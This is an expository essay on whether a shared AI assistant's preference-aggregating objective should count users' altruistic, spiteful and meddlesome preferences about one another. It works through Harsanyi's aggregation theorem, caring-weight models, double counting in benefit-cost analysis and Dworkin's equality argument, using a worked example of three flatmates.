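# Preferences about other people in a shared AI assistant's objective: altruism, spite and meddling

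## The weighted sum and where preferences about other people enter it

A shared assistant is an AI system that acts for several users at once and must choose when they want different things. Examples include a program that runs the heating and grocery budget for three flatmates, and an office scheduler that controls the only large meeting room. The usual proposal for turning several people's wants into a single decision is a weighted sum, which assigns a number to how much each user wants an option, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. But people also have wishes about one another. They wish their friends well and some of their rivals ill, and most have views on how other people ought to live. Designers of shared assistants have to decide whether to include such wishes in the sum, a question long disputed in moral philosophy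 and in welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks social arrangements by how well they serve people.

The proposal is close to orthodoxy in AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list four theses behind the dominant approach to making AI act on human values. One is that an AI serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this thesis and would rather have AI systems follow norms that the people concerned could agree on, but they concede that applied work typically aggregates preferences.

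The assistance game makes the problem more precise. Stuart Russell proposes it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as an alternative to building machines that pursue a fixed objective. In the simplest version, one person and one machine act together. The person knows the payoff function, which scores every possible outcome. The machine's only job is to maximise this function, but it doesn't know what the function is. It therefore starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it as it observes what the person does. The person may act differently because the machine is there, for instance by deliberately showing it what they like. Russell's main concern is control. Under the model's assumptions, a machine that is unsure what the person wants gains nothing by stopping the person from switching it off.

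A machine with one user has one set of preferences to satisfy, but a machine with several users could learn perfectly what each of them wants and still have no instructions for when they disagree. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* compares this to the old question of how a moral person or government should act, except that the machine has no preferences of its own.

### Harsanyi's theorem

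The best-known argument for using a weighted sum, rather than a vote or a rule that favours whoever is worst off, is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derives the sum from premises that Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, count as standard economics. The premises concern gambles, which fits an assistant's choices because their outcomes are hardly ever certain. A cheaper boiler, for example, brings some chance of a warm winter and some chance of a breakdown in January. In plain words, the premises are as follows.

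1. Each user ranks gambles coherently. The user can compare any two gambles, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mixing the same chance of some third thing into both gambles does not reverse a preference between them. And no outcome is so good or so bad that it swamps everything else however small its probability.
2. The assistant's objective ranks gambles coherently in the same sense.
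3. The objective respects unanimity. This is the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers one option to another, the objective prefers it too. There is a matching condition for indifference, under which the objective ranks two gambles equal whenever every user does. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, gives the 1955 theorem in this second form.

By an earlier result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the first premise lets us attach a number uᵢ to each outcome for each user i, such that the user always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. The second premise gives the objective a number U of the same sort. Harsanyi's conclusion is that the two must be related like this:

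U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here the a's are fixed weights, one per user, and any constant added to the sum has no effect on choices. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato distinguishes how the signs of the weights depend on the unanimity conditions imposed. The indifference condition alone allows negative weights, so the objective could count a user's satisfaction as a loss. If the objective must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every user does, no weight is negative. Strictly positive weights require that the objective also prefer any change that at least one user prefers and nobody objects to.

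The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI and concludes that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) This is a little too strong. An assistant that always maximises the lowest expected utility among its users never goes against a unanimous preference, even though its objective is not a weighted sum. It violates the second premise instead, because it may strictly prefer tossing a coin between two outcomes to having either one for certain, which no expected-utility maximiser does. So the theorem leaves a choice between a weighted sum, an objective that sometimes violates unanimity, and one that departs from expected-utility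 theory.

The theorem does not require the weights to be equal, and its premises alone cannot fix them, because each uᵢ has an arbitrary scale. Doubling one user's numbers and halving that user's weight leaves every ranking unchanged, so somebody has to supply the comparisons between people. The theorem also assumes that users agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that no objective can meet the corresponding premises if two users agree about at least one choice but differ both in what they want and in how likely they think things are. Flatmates who disagree about whether the cheap boiler will break down are already in this position.

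Another objection, which the economist Amartya Sen pressed against Harsanyi, is that uᵢ records preferences among gambles, and treating it as a measure of how well a person's life goes needs its own defence. Someone who takes a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000 may get less out of the second $500 than the first, or may just dislike risk, and uᵢ is the same in both cases.

### Where other people come in

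Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to show why the objective is a sum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is the worst thing either of them can get. In one coin toss, both get their favourite fruit on heads and a coconut on tails. In another, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither has a reason to prefer one toss, and the objective must rank them equally. The objective therefore cannot include a bonus for Ann and Bob doing well together, and without bonuses of that kind it is a sum.

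But suppose Ann minds eating a coconut while Bob enjoys a strawberry. She now has a reason to favour the first toss, in which they win or lose together, so her equal chances no longer imply that she is indifferent between the tosses. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, because none of its premises requires Ann's utility to depend only on her own fruit. The users in the theorem rank gambles over social states, and a social state covers everyone's circumstances. Ann can therefore assign a lower utility to "Ann coconut, Bob strawberry" than to "both coconuts", and the weighted sum includes that utility like any other.

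Economists have long noticed this. When Mongin and Pivato set out another of Harsanyi's theorems, they define a person's preferences over the whole income distribution, not only over that person's place in it, expressly so that people may care about the social state as a whole. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) point out in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* that the Pareto condition makes each person's utility count positively, and that nothing in their framework prevents the preferences behind that utility from being malevolent. A shared assistant that learns what Ben wants by observing his choices picks up his feelings about other people along with his preferences about his own life.

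Selinger (1986), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences*, settled the mathematical question by proving the theorem without assuming that individuals have selfish preferences, an assumption he considered rather restrictive. He uses "selfish" as a technical term. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof depended on an unstated assumption, roughly that different people's outcomes can be recombined freely, so that Ann could get any outcome regardless of what Bob gets. Selinger's proof is among those that do not need this assumption. Without it, the proof requires some unintuitive linear algebra and the weights are no longer unique.

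Strong ties between people can make the weights indeterminate. If Ann and Bob each care about the other exactly as much as about themselves, their utilities coincide, and an objective that gives each of them a weight of 1 ranks all outcomes the same way as one that gives Ann 2 and Bob 0. The assistant's choices are the same either way, but one cannot always tell from an objective how much it favours each person.

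So the theorem neither excludes preferences about other people nor gives any reason to count them. Under the theorem, an objective that must respect unanimity among certain rankings is a weighted sum of the utilities that represent those rankings, but whoever applies the theorem chooses the rankings. If they rank outcomes by what each user prefers, everything considered, the sum includes all kind and spiteful preferences about others. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, following the philosopher John Broome, instead use what is good for each person, so a grudge against Bob enters the sum only if Bob's misfortune makes the grudge-holder's own life go better. The algebra is the same in both cases. (Selinger himself thought the theorem was of limited use as an argument for average utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise average utility.) An argument for or against counting preferences about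 others has to come from somewhere else, and it may well depend on the kind of preference.

### Personal and external preferences

A personal preference is about what one gets or does oneself, while an external preference is about what other people get or do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew this distinction to argue that counting external preferences fails to treat people as equals.

Harsanyi's vocabulary can mislead here. In a passage that *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes from 1982, he defines social utility in terms of people's "personal preferences", which sounds as though he meant to leave the external ones out. But his contrast is with moral preferences, the ones a person has when judging impartially, and in that sense a grudge is as personal as a taste for strawberries. (He did exclude antisocial preferences, on separate ethical grounds.)

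One kind of external preference is altruistic, a wish that another person do well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is too ill to use a theatre ticket and calls the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. The call is purely altruistic even though it involves no sacrifice.

An antisocial preference is a wish that another person fare worse, from spite, malice, envy or resentment. A man who hopes it rains on his former business partner's wedding has one. People can come into conflict over something scarce with only personal preferences. Two drivers who want the same parking space, for example, would each be happy if the other found a space round the corner.

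Meddlesome or nosy preferences are about choices that belong to another person's private life, and they can be well meant or hostile. For example, a mother who wants her grown-up son to shave off his beard may love him and want this for his own good, but her preference is still meddlesome because the choice is his.

Finally, people have moral and political preferences about how things should be arranged for people in general. For example, a taxpayer with no children may want the town to provide free school lunches. This preference is external because other people's children will eat the lunches, though it seems odd to group it with a spiteful wish for rain at someone's wedding.

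A single wish can belong to several of these kinds at once. A vegetarian who wants no meat in a shared flat may dislike the smell, worry about her flatmates' arteries, disapprove of what they eat in their own rooms, and believe that killing animals is wrong. Only the first is a personal preference, and she might be unable to say how much each contributes to her wish. An assistant that is told only "no meat, please" has even less information about her reasons.

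### A linear model of caring

Altruistic and antisocial preferences fit a simple formula. Hänni, in *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, works with two numbers for each person. The first is personal well-being, xᵢ: how well i's own life goes, leaving out what i wants for others. The second is all-in utility, uᵢ, which represents everything i prefers, including what i wants for others, and which i tries to maximise. The link between them is

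uᵢ = xᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone other than i. The number wᵢⱼ is i's caring weight for j. It gives how much one unit of j's well-being adds to i's all-in utility, on a scale where a unit of i's own well-being adds 1.

A completely selfish person has caring weights of zero, while a completely altruistic person has a weight of 1 for everybody. Hänni gives the intermediate example of a mother who has a weight of ½ for her partner and each of her children, and one ten-thousandth for everyone outside the family. Her weight for strangers is just high enough that she would give her life to save ten thousand of them.

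A preference too weak to show up in anybody's private conduct could still move a sum over a large population. Hänni imagines a country of 10 million rich people, each 100 times as wealthy as each of 10 million poor people abroad, and assumes that well-being grows with the logarithm of wealth. A transfer of $100 then helps a poor person about 100 times as much as it hurts a rich one. A rich citizen with the same caring weight for everybody else will want to give $100 privately only if that weight is above about one hundredth. But the citizen will want a law that transfers $100 from every rich person to the poor if the weight is above roughly one billionth, because the law brings about ten million transfers and the citizen pays for only one of them.

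The formula is a simplification that leaves out some important things. Its weights apply to other people's well-being x, not their all-in utility u. If Ana instead wanted Ben to get whatever he wants, and he wants her to be happy, among other things, part of her concern for him would become concern for her own happiness. Constant weights also cannot express a concern for fairness, since someone who dislikes gaps between people cares more about whoever happens to be behind. And a meddlesome preference may have nothing to do with well-being. The mother might agree that her son is happier with the beard and still want it gone. Including her wish, or the taxpayer's, would require a separate term for what people do or for which rules are in force.

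Hänni also assumes that no caring weight is below zero. A natural extension is to allow negative weights, which brings antisocial preferences into the model. For example, someone with a weight of −0.5 for a rival loses half a unit of all-in utility for every unit of well-being the rival gains.

### Ana, Ben and Carl

Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Carl, share a household assistant. It has the money for one job this month. Under plan P, it refits the kitchen, where Ana and Ben cook together most evenings. Carl works nights, eats at work and rarely uses the kitchen. Under plan Q, it soundproofs Carl's bedroom so that he can sleep during the day. The table gives each person's well-being under the two plans, on a scale that we assume is comparable between people.

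| Personal well-being (x) | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P (kitchen) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan Q (soundproofing) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Ana and Ben are close friends, and each has a caring weight of 0.5 for the other. Ben has resented Carl since a quarrel over a deposit, so his caring weight for Carl is −0.5. Ana has nothing against Carl but does not care about his sleep, and Carl is indifferent to both of them, so these weights are zero. Including each person's weight of 1 for themselves, the caring weights are as follows.

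| Who cares | about Ana | about Ben | about Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Writing u(Ana) for Ana's all-in utility, x(Ana) for her personal well-being, and so on for the others, we have

u(Ana) = x(Ana) + 0.5 x(Ben)

u(Ben) = x(Ben) + 0.5 x(Ana) − 0.5 x(Carl)

u(Carl) = x(Carl)

The assistant can add up the x's or the u's, and Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both. It could also add up something in between, for example by counting Ana and Ben's friendship but not Ben's resentment.

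Russell lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open research problems for AI that affects more than one person, and refers to Harsanyi on the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also count antisocial preferences among the difficulties that proponents of the preference-based approach acknowledge. "Evil" is too strong a word for Ben's grudge about a deposit, but his preferences raise the same formal problem.

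Russell next lists relative preferences and positional goods, goods that people value for how they compare with what others have, such as a house with the best view in the street. These are awkward because they can produce Ben's numbers without any ill will. Suppose Ben had never quarrelled with Carl but valued his lead over Carl as much as his own well-being. Leaving Ana aside, his utility would be x(Ben) + [x(Ben) − x(Carl)], or 2x(Ben) − x(Carl). Halving this, so that his own well-being again has a weight of 1, gives a caring weight for Carl of −0.5. Russell leaves both issues open, along with the question of how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

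## Counting altruism twice

Suppose Ben forgives Carl for the quarrel over the deposit, so his caring weight for Carl rises from −0.5 to zero. Ana and Ben care about each other with a weight of 0.5, and nobody in the flat wishes anyone harm. Even so, if an assistant adds up all-in utilities, Carl can lose his soundproofing because Ana and Ben are friends.

### Effective weights

Say the assistant gives each user i a weight aᵢ and maximises a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ. Each uᵢ contains i's own well-being plus some fraction of the well-being of everyone i cares about, so one person's well-being can turn up in several places. Person j's well-being, xⱼ, appears in j's own utility, where it has a weight of aⱼ. It appears again in the utility of each person i who cares about j, where it has a weight of aᵢ times the caring weight wᵢⱼ. Collecting these terms, we can rewrite the objective as e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ,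 where

eⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ

and the sum runs over everyone other than j. The number eⱼ is j's effective weight. The designer chooses the a's, but the e's also depend on who is fond of whom.

When every a equals 1, Ana has an effective weight of 1.5, with 1 from her own utility and 0.5 from Ben's. Ben also has 1.5, and Carl has 1.

| | Plan P (kitchen) | Plan Q (soundproofing) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of personal well-being | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |
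| Sum of all-in utility | 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |

So an assistant that adds up personal well-being soundproofs Carl's room, and one that adds up all-in utility refits the kitchen. Carl loses under all-in utility because neither flatmate cares about him. Caring about them would not help him. If he gave each of them a weight of 0.5, their effective weights would rise to 2 and the kitchen would win by 16 to 10.

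Affection that everyone receives equally makes no difference to the choice. If all three flatmates cared about each other with a weight of 0.5, everybody's effective weight would be 2 and Q would win by 20 to 16, the same proportion as 10 to 8. The friendship affects the choice because it leaves somebody out. In a larger group, even weak feelings can have a big effect. If 40 people in an office each care about a well-liked colleague with a weight of 0.05, that colleague has an effective weight of 3, while a newcomer nobody knows has 1.

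### Caring about each other's all-in utility

So far Ana's concern for Ben has stopped at his personal well-being. In the feedback version of the model, the two friends care about each other's all-in utility instead:

u(Ana) = x(Ana) + 0.5 u(Ben)

u(Ben) = x(Ben) + 0.5 u(Ana)

An extra unit of well-being for Ana now adds 1 to her utility, which adds ½ to Ben's, which adds ¼ to Ana's, and so on. Ana's gains come to 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and Ben's to ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3, so the sum of their utilities rises by 2. Ana's effective weight therefore rises from 1.5 to 2, and so does Ben's. Plan P wins by 16 to 10.

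The two definitions are circular. Demski's *Comparing Utilities* raises this problem for altruistic agents in general: we can't finish defining one person's utility function until we have defined the others', and those may refer back to the first person. The circularity is harmless as long as each round of sympathy is weaker than the one before. If Ana and Ben have the same caring weight w, between 0 and 1, their effective weights are each 1/(1 − w), which is 2 when w is 0.5, 10 when w is 0.9 and 100 when w is 0.99.

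At w = 1 the equations may not have a solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) borrows an example from the economist David Pearce in which each of two people has a utility equal to 1 plus the other's. No pair of finite numbers satisfies both equations. When each person has a weight of 2 for the other, the equations have a solution, but it is absurd, because an improvement in either person's life lowers both utilities. Pearce's explanation is that no process of adjustment could reach this solution. If Ana lost one unit of utility, Ben would lose two, Ana would then lose another four, and the losses would keep growing.

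With unequal weights, the equations for two people's utilities have a finite solution if the product of the weights is below 1. A mother may therefore have a weight of 1.5 for a son who has a weight of 0.4 for her. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, analyses larger groups with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A simple sufficient condition is that each person's weights for all the others total less than 1. Groups of friends can reach this limit with smaller individual weights than couples can. For example, if three flatmates each have a weight of 0.5 for each of the other two, there is in general no finite solution. If sympathy is not linear, there may be more than one solution. Ray and Vohra note that when each of two people has a utility equal to the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1, and the equations don't determine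 which.

Feedback seems to make the problem worse for Carl only because it changes the units of Ana's utility. With feedback, her utility is 4/3 x(Ana) + 2/3 x(Ben), which is 4/3 times her old utility, x(Ana) + 0.5 x(Ben), so she ranks every plan and every gamble exactly as she did before. An assistant could never tell from her choices which version was true of her, yet her effective weight is 1.5 without feedback and 2 with it.

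### The result depends on the scale

The caring model fixes those units by giving each person a weight of 1 for their own well-being, which gives altruists a larger total weight. Ana's weights add up to 1.5 and Carl's to 1, so Ana's preferences count for more in the sum than Carl's, only because she cares about more people.

Suppose we give every user the same total instead, by dividing each user's weights by their sum:

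u(Ana) = ⅔ x(Ana) + ⅓ x(Ben)

u(Ben) = ⅔ x(Ben) + ⅓ x(Ana)

u(Carl) = x(Carl)

These add up to x(Ana) + x(Ben) + x(Carl). Ana gives a third of her influence to Ben and gets a third of his in return, so their mutual altruism cancels out and Q wins again by 10 to 8.

One-sided altruism doesn't cancel. If Ana cares about Ben but he doesn't care about her, her effective weight drops to 2/3 and his rises to 4/3. Suppose the assistant can run one errand this evening, worth 5 units to Ana or 3 to Ben. Ana would rather have the errand herself, since Ben's 3 units are worth only 1.5 to her. On the original scale she gets it, by 5 to 4.5. On the new scale, which protected Carl from the effects of other people's friendship, Ben gets it by 4 to about 3.3, so Ana loses the errand because she cares about him.

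Karni and Weymark defend relative utilitarianism, which uses a different scale and sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0 before adding utilities. They derive it from Harsanyi's axioms and a condition of impartiality between two people whose opposed preferences are equally strong. When P and Q are the only options, this amounts to a majority vote. Ana and Ben outvote Carl by 2 to 1, and would do so even if they disliked each other, as long as both still wanted the kitchen.

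| Scale of each user's utility | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Own well-being has weight 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Own well-being has weight 1, with feedback | 16 | 10 |
| Weights total 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Best option 1, worst option 0 | 2 | 1 |

The preferences are the same in every row, so a designer who says "we just add up what people want" hasn't specified what the assistant will do.

### Is "double counting" the right charge?

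The usual complaint against all-in utility is that it counts some interests twice. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, illustrates it with a society of two people, a man who cares only about his own welfare and a woman who has a caring weight of 0.5 for him. In one state, his welfare is 2 and hers is 7, and in another, his is 6 and hers is 2. The first state has more total welfare, 9 against 8, but the second has more all-in utility, 11 against 10. Ng concludes that the society should choose the state with more welfare. Adding up welfare already takes the man's interests fully into account, and including the woman's concern for him would count them one and a half times.

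Even counting her concern for the man, the woman prefers the state in which she has 7, by 8 to 5. Yet her concern tips the total towards the other state. If she could hide her concern, she would get the state she prefers.

Ng considers the reply that the man deserves the extra weight because his welfare matters to two people and hers to only one. Ng answers with an analogy to parents and children. The law steps in when parents neglect a child, to make the child's welfare count as much as the parents'. Making it count for more would overcorrect.

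Still, "double counting" is not quite the right name for the problem. If Ana and Ben are both cold and want the window shut, the assistant counts the closed window twice, and nobody objects, because two people have something at stake. Counting something twice is a mistake only if there is just one interest to count. The name also doesn't fit when each user's weights total 1, because everybody then has the same amount of influence and Ana has used some of hers for Ben. Ng's ratio of one and a half to one is a real feature of his example, since he assumes that we can compare welfare between people, but it describes a distribution of influence, not an error in arithmetic. One remaining complaint is that it is unfair for popular people to get more than unpopular ones, and Dworkin's equality argument is a version of this. The other is that Ana may have nothing at stake in Ben's dinner, however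 much she wants him to enjoy it.

### Alice and Bob's apartment

Economists met the same question in benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what each affected person would pay for a project, such as a safer road or a cleaner river, and compares the total with the cost. People will often pay for benefits to others. Viscusi, Magat and Forrest surveyed residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, who said on average that they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. A project could easily pass or fail depending on whether the analyst includes what people would pay for the benefit of others.

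In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) illustrates the problem with two friends, Alice and Bob, who share an apartment but keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month in rent, they can move to a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The total benefit is $200 without the altruism and $300 with it, so whether they should move depends on whether we count the altruism.

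They shouldn't move. If they split the extra rent, Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25. Bob loses the same amount on the lounge. Because Alice cares about Bob, his loss gives her another reason to stay. The $300 figure is too high because it includes her pleasure in Bob's lounge but omits her regret at his rent. Once we include both, each of them is better off moving only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of their private values.

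The argument extends to any number of people who are purely altruistic, meaning that each wants the others to do well by their own lights. If the private values of a project add up to more than its cost, the cost can be divided so that everyone pays less than the project is worth to them. Everyone then gains privately and has no reason to regret the effect on anyone else, so any project that passes the private-value test could make everyone better off. The converse fails, because people may all welcome a project that leaves one of them privately worse off for a friend's sake. But Bergstrom shows that, under standard assumptions about the shape of preferences and costs, private values give the right direction of change if there is no gift of money between the parties that everyone would already welcome.

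To apply this to the flat, suppose the flatmates can compensate each other, and that a payment takes as much well-being from the payer as it gives to the recipient. Carl could have his room soundproofed and pay 4.5 units to each of the others. Ana and Ben would then have 4.5 each and Carl would have 1, compared with 4, 4 and 0 under plan P. All three prefer this deal, even when their friendship is counted. An assistant that chose the kitchen because 12 is more than 10 would have missed it.

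But if Carl has nothing to offer, the private-value test can't help him. Bergstrom says that benefit-cost analysis identifies projects that could benefit everyone, but can't recommend a project outright without instructions for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. A weighted sum is such an instruction. The sum of Alice's and Bob's all-in utilities gives the correct verdict on the apartment because it includes the sympathetic costs along with the sympathetic benefits. The apartment example is therefore a warning against counting the sympathetic benefits without the costs. It doesn't show that an assistant must leave out altruism entirely when somebody has to lose.

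Bergstrom had reached his conclusion in earlier work, and the economist Paul Milgrom also favoured private values in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993). Several environmental economists at the conference where Milgrom presented the paper found this hard to accept. Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. That may be true, but then Alice's regret at Bob's rent is legitimate too, and counting both feelings brings us back to $200. Hanemann's objection is stronger when nobody's private value covers the thing that people care about. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask how much a household would pay to increase the population of whooping cranes. Many people who will never see a crane would pay something, and leaving out their wish would not remove a duplicate, because the total doesn't include any valuation by the cranes themselves.

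### When the altruist has ideas about what is good for others

In *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, Johansson and Kriström (2021) define a pure altruist as someone who cares about another person's well-being and respects that person's preferences. A paternalistic altruist cares about one aspect of the other person's life, such as health or wealth, regardless of what that person would prefer.

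The distinction reverses the conclusion about the apartment. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have a lounge and would pay $50 towards it, but doesn't care how much money he has left. Bob feels the same about her study. At a rent of $250, each pays $125 and gets $100 of benefit from their own room and $50 from the other's, so both are $25 better off. They should move, and $300 is now the right measure of the benefits. In an intermediate case, where each values the other's spare dollars at a quarter of their own, the highest rent worth paying is $240.

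In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, Jones-Lee (1991) proved a result of this kind for the values that governments use when deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. Within a utilitarian framework, these values should include the full amount that people would pay for others' safety if and only if altruists care about others' safety but are indifferent to everything else that affects others' utility. In *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (1992), he extended the analysis to more kinds and degrees of concern. *The Value of Human Life* criticises government agencies for ignoring what people would pay to reduce risks to others. It argues that the standard economic argument for ignoring these amounts overlooks safety-focused altruism.

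It is a little perverse that a friend who respects Bob's own priorities adds nothing to the total, while one who wants him to have a lounge, even if he would rather have the money, adds $50. This happens because respectful concern follows the balance of gains and losses already contained in the private values, while paternalistic concern adds something new. That hardly settles whether an assistant ought to give any weight to Alice's wish about Bob's living arrangements, which is well meant but also somewhat meddlesome.

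The kind of altruism also affects how people answer survey questions about a project's value. Johansson and Kriström show that a pure altruist who believes that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them will offer only her own private value, because the others then neither gain nor lose. If the survey question charges everyone the same amount, others may gain or lose, so her answer can differ from her private value. In their numerical example, two people each have an income of 20,000 after tax, the project increases an environmental good by 1%, and its private value to the altruist is about 198. If the other person would gain from paying the common price, she accepts prices up to about 264. If the other person cares more about money, and so would lose by paying the altruist's private value, she accepts prices only up to about 159. Altruism can therefore make people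 understate a project's value as well as overstate it.

In *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, Beeson, Chilton and colleagues recently proposed a method meant to keep people's concern for each other without these distortions. They put each person behind a veil of ignorance, as Harsanyi did, where people know the distribution of benefits and taxes but have an equal chance of occupying any position. Each person states the most that society should spend on the project, and the analyst averages the answers. In a simulated society of three people with different incomes, who all have a caring weight of 0.2 for one another, four projects each bring total benefits of £600. The citizen valuations come to £600 in every case, and so do the private ones, as expected from Bergstrom's result. When people know their own position and include their altruism, the sum of what they would pay varies between £558 and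 £602, depending on who benefits and who pays the tax.

The methods give different answers when people are paternalistic. If the same three people care about each other's benefits but not each other's taxes, the formula of Beeson and colleagues gives a citizen value of £840, while the private values still total £600. Their argument for the citizen value assumes that everyone has the same preferences about others and that the value of money is constant. The veil doesn't necessarily protect Carl, either. In their model, the benefit to a person in position p has a weight of 1 + (N − 1)αₚ, where N is the number of people and αₚ is the weight that everyone else gives to that position. This is the same as the effective weight. If everyone gave Ana's and Ben's positions a weight of 0.25 and Carl's a weight of zero, the three would have effective weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, as before. The veil stops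 people from favouring themselves, but it protects unpopular people only if it also makes everyone forget whom they like, which is more plausible when the positions are "poorest" and "richest" than when they are "Ben" and "Carl".

### Being happier, and merely wanting

Whether Ana has a stake in Ben's dinner depends on how she cares about him. Ng distinguishes two effects that usually occur together. The "minding" effect is that another person's good fortune makes one happier. The "concerning" effect is that one wants the other person to do well, and would choose accordingly, beyond any happiness it brings oneself. Most parents show both effects. They are happy when their children are happy, and they also make sacrifices for them that this happiness doesn't fully make up for.

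Ng reports that some economists doubt whether mere concern exists, since a person who chooses to help is presumably happier for it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. Button A sends you to a place of bliss worth 1,000 trillion units of happiness and everyone else to hell. Button B gives you 999 trillion units and everyone else a pleasant 100 trillion. You will forget the present world at once, so you will feel no guilt after pressing A and no satisfaction after pressing B. Ng would press B without hesitation and expects that most people would too. They would be choosing less happiness for themselves for the sake of others, which the doubters thought impossible.

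Ng would include minding in the sum but exclude mere concern. If Ben's good fortune makes Ana happy, her happiness is part of how her own life goes, so it belongs in x(Ana), and including it is not double counting. If she only wants Ben to do well, his well-being is already in the sum on his own account. Ng thinks Harsanyi went too far in excluding all external preferences. A mother's grief at her child's death concerns somebody else, but it may hurt her more than starvation would, and it would be odd to disregard it because her preference was external.

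Ng also argues that only happiness ultimately counts. Harsanyi had already replaced people's actual preferences with informed preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, and had excluded spurious ones such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day. Ng argues that curing the compulsion is good, but denying the sufferer water to wash with is bad, because the two affect the person's happiness differently. He adds that many of our desires evolved because they helped spread our genes, and satisfying them may do us no good. He also considers it clear that if computers had preferences but no feelings, their preferences would not count morally.

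This last step goes well beyond what the treatment of altruism requires. To exclude mere concern, we need only an account of personal well-being that leaves out what people want for others, and it could include achievement or knowledge as well as happiness. Someone who would refuse a lifetime on a pleasure machine can accept Ng's view of double counting and reject his view of value. Ng puts the burden of argument on such people because everyone can feel that enjoyment is good in itself, but that feeling doesn't show that enjoyment is the only thing good in itself. He allows that, in practice, satisfying preferences may often be the best way to make people happy.

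Ng's distinction also may not protect Carl. Ng describes a lottery that will decide which of two people dies. They are alike in age and ability, but S is single and has no close friends, while M has many relatives who would grieve for her. He thinks most people would hope that M survives, and he sees no double counting in that, because the grief would be real suffering. By the same reasoning, if the figures for plan P leave out the pleasure that Ana and Ben take in each other's evenings in the kitchen, Ng would have the assistant add it. Suppose each becomes m units happier for every unit that the other gains from the kitchen. Plan P then scores 8(1 + m), which beats the 10 for soundproofing once m is above 0.25. So if more than half of their caring weight of 0.5 consists of felt happiness, the assistant would still choose the kitchen under Ng's rule, leaving Carl unable to sleep.

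## Dworkin's argument that counting external preferences treats people unequally

Ng's rule can still deprive Carl of sleep because the other two like each other more than they like him. On Dworkin's view, a procedure that allows this does not treat Carl as their equal.

### The argument and its cases

*Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) is mainly about law, and it defends rights that people hold against the state even when overriding them would serve the general interest. Dworkin still thought the general interest was a good enough reason for most laws that limit freedom, such as a rule making Lexington Avenue one-way, and he didn't object to adding up preferences as such. His argument about when this kind of reason fails has four steps.

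1. Adding up preferences is attractive mainly because it puts each person's wishes on a par with everyone else's.
2. If the sum includes external preferences, a person's chance of getting what they want depends on how much others like or respect them or their way of life, and not only on the competing demands for the same resources.
3. So when external preferences tip the balance, the fact that a policy has the highest total doesn't justify it to the losers in a way that respects their right to be treated as equals.
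4. The only defensible sum therefore leaves external preferences out.

In one of the book's examples, many citizens who are not ill hold racist political views and want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient instead of a black patient who needs it more. If their wishes count, the white patient may get the medicine, although only the two patients have any use for it. Friendly wishes can have the same effect. People who never swim may support a new swimming pool for the sake of those who do, and the pool may then be chosen over a theatre that more people would have used.

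The book also compares two law-school cases, as DeBell explains in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education*. The University of Texas refused to admit Sweatt because he was black. The University of Washington, which gave some minority applicants an advantage, rejected DeFunis, who was white. Dworkin wanted to condemn the first policy and defend the second, and he thought the case for excluding black applicants relied on external preferences in a way that the case for helping them did not. People can support the same policy because of personal or external preferences. A white applicant may favour segregation because it removes some of his competitors, which is personal, or because he despises black people, which is external.

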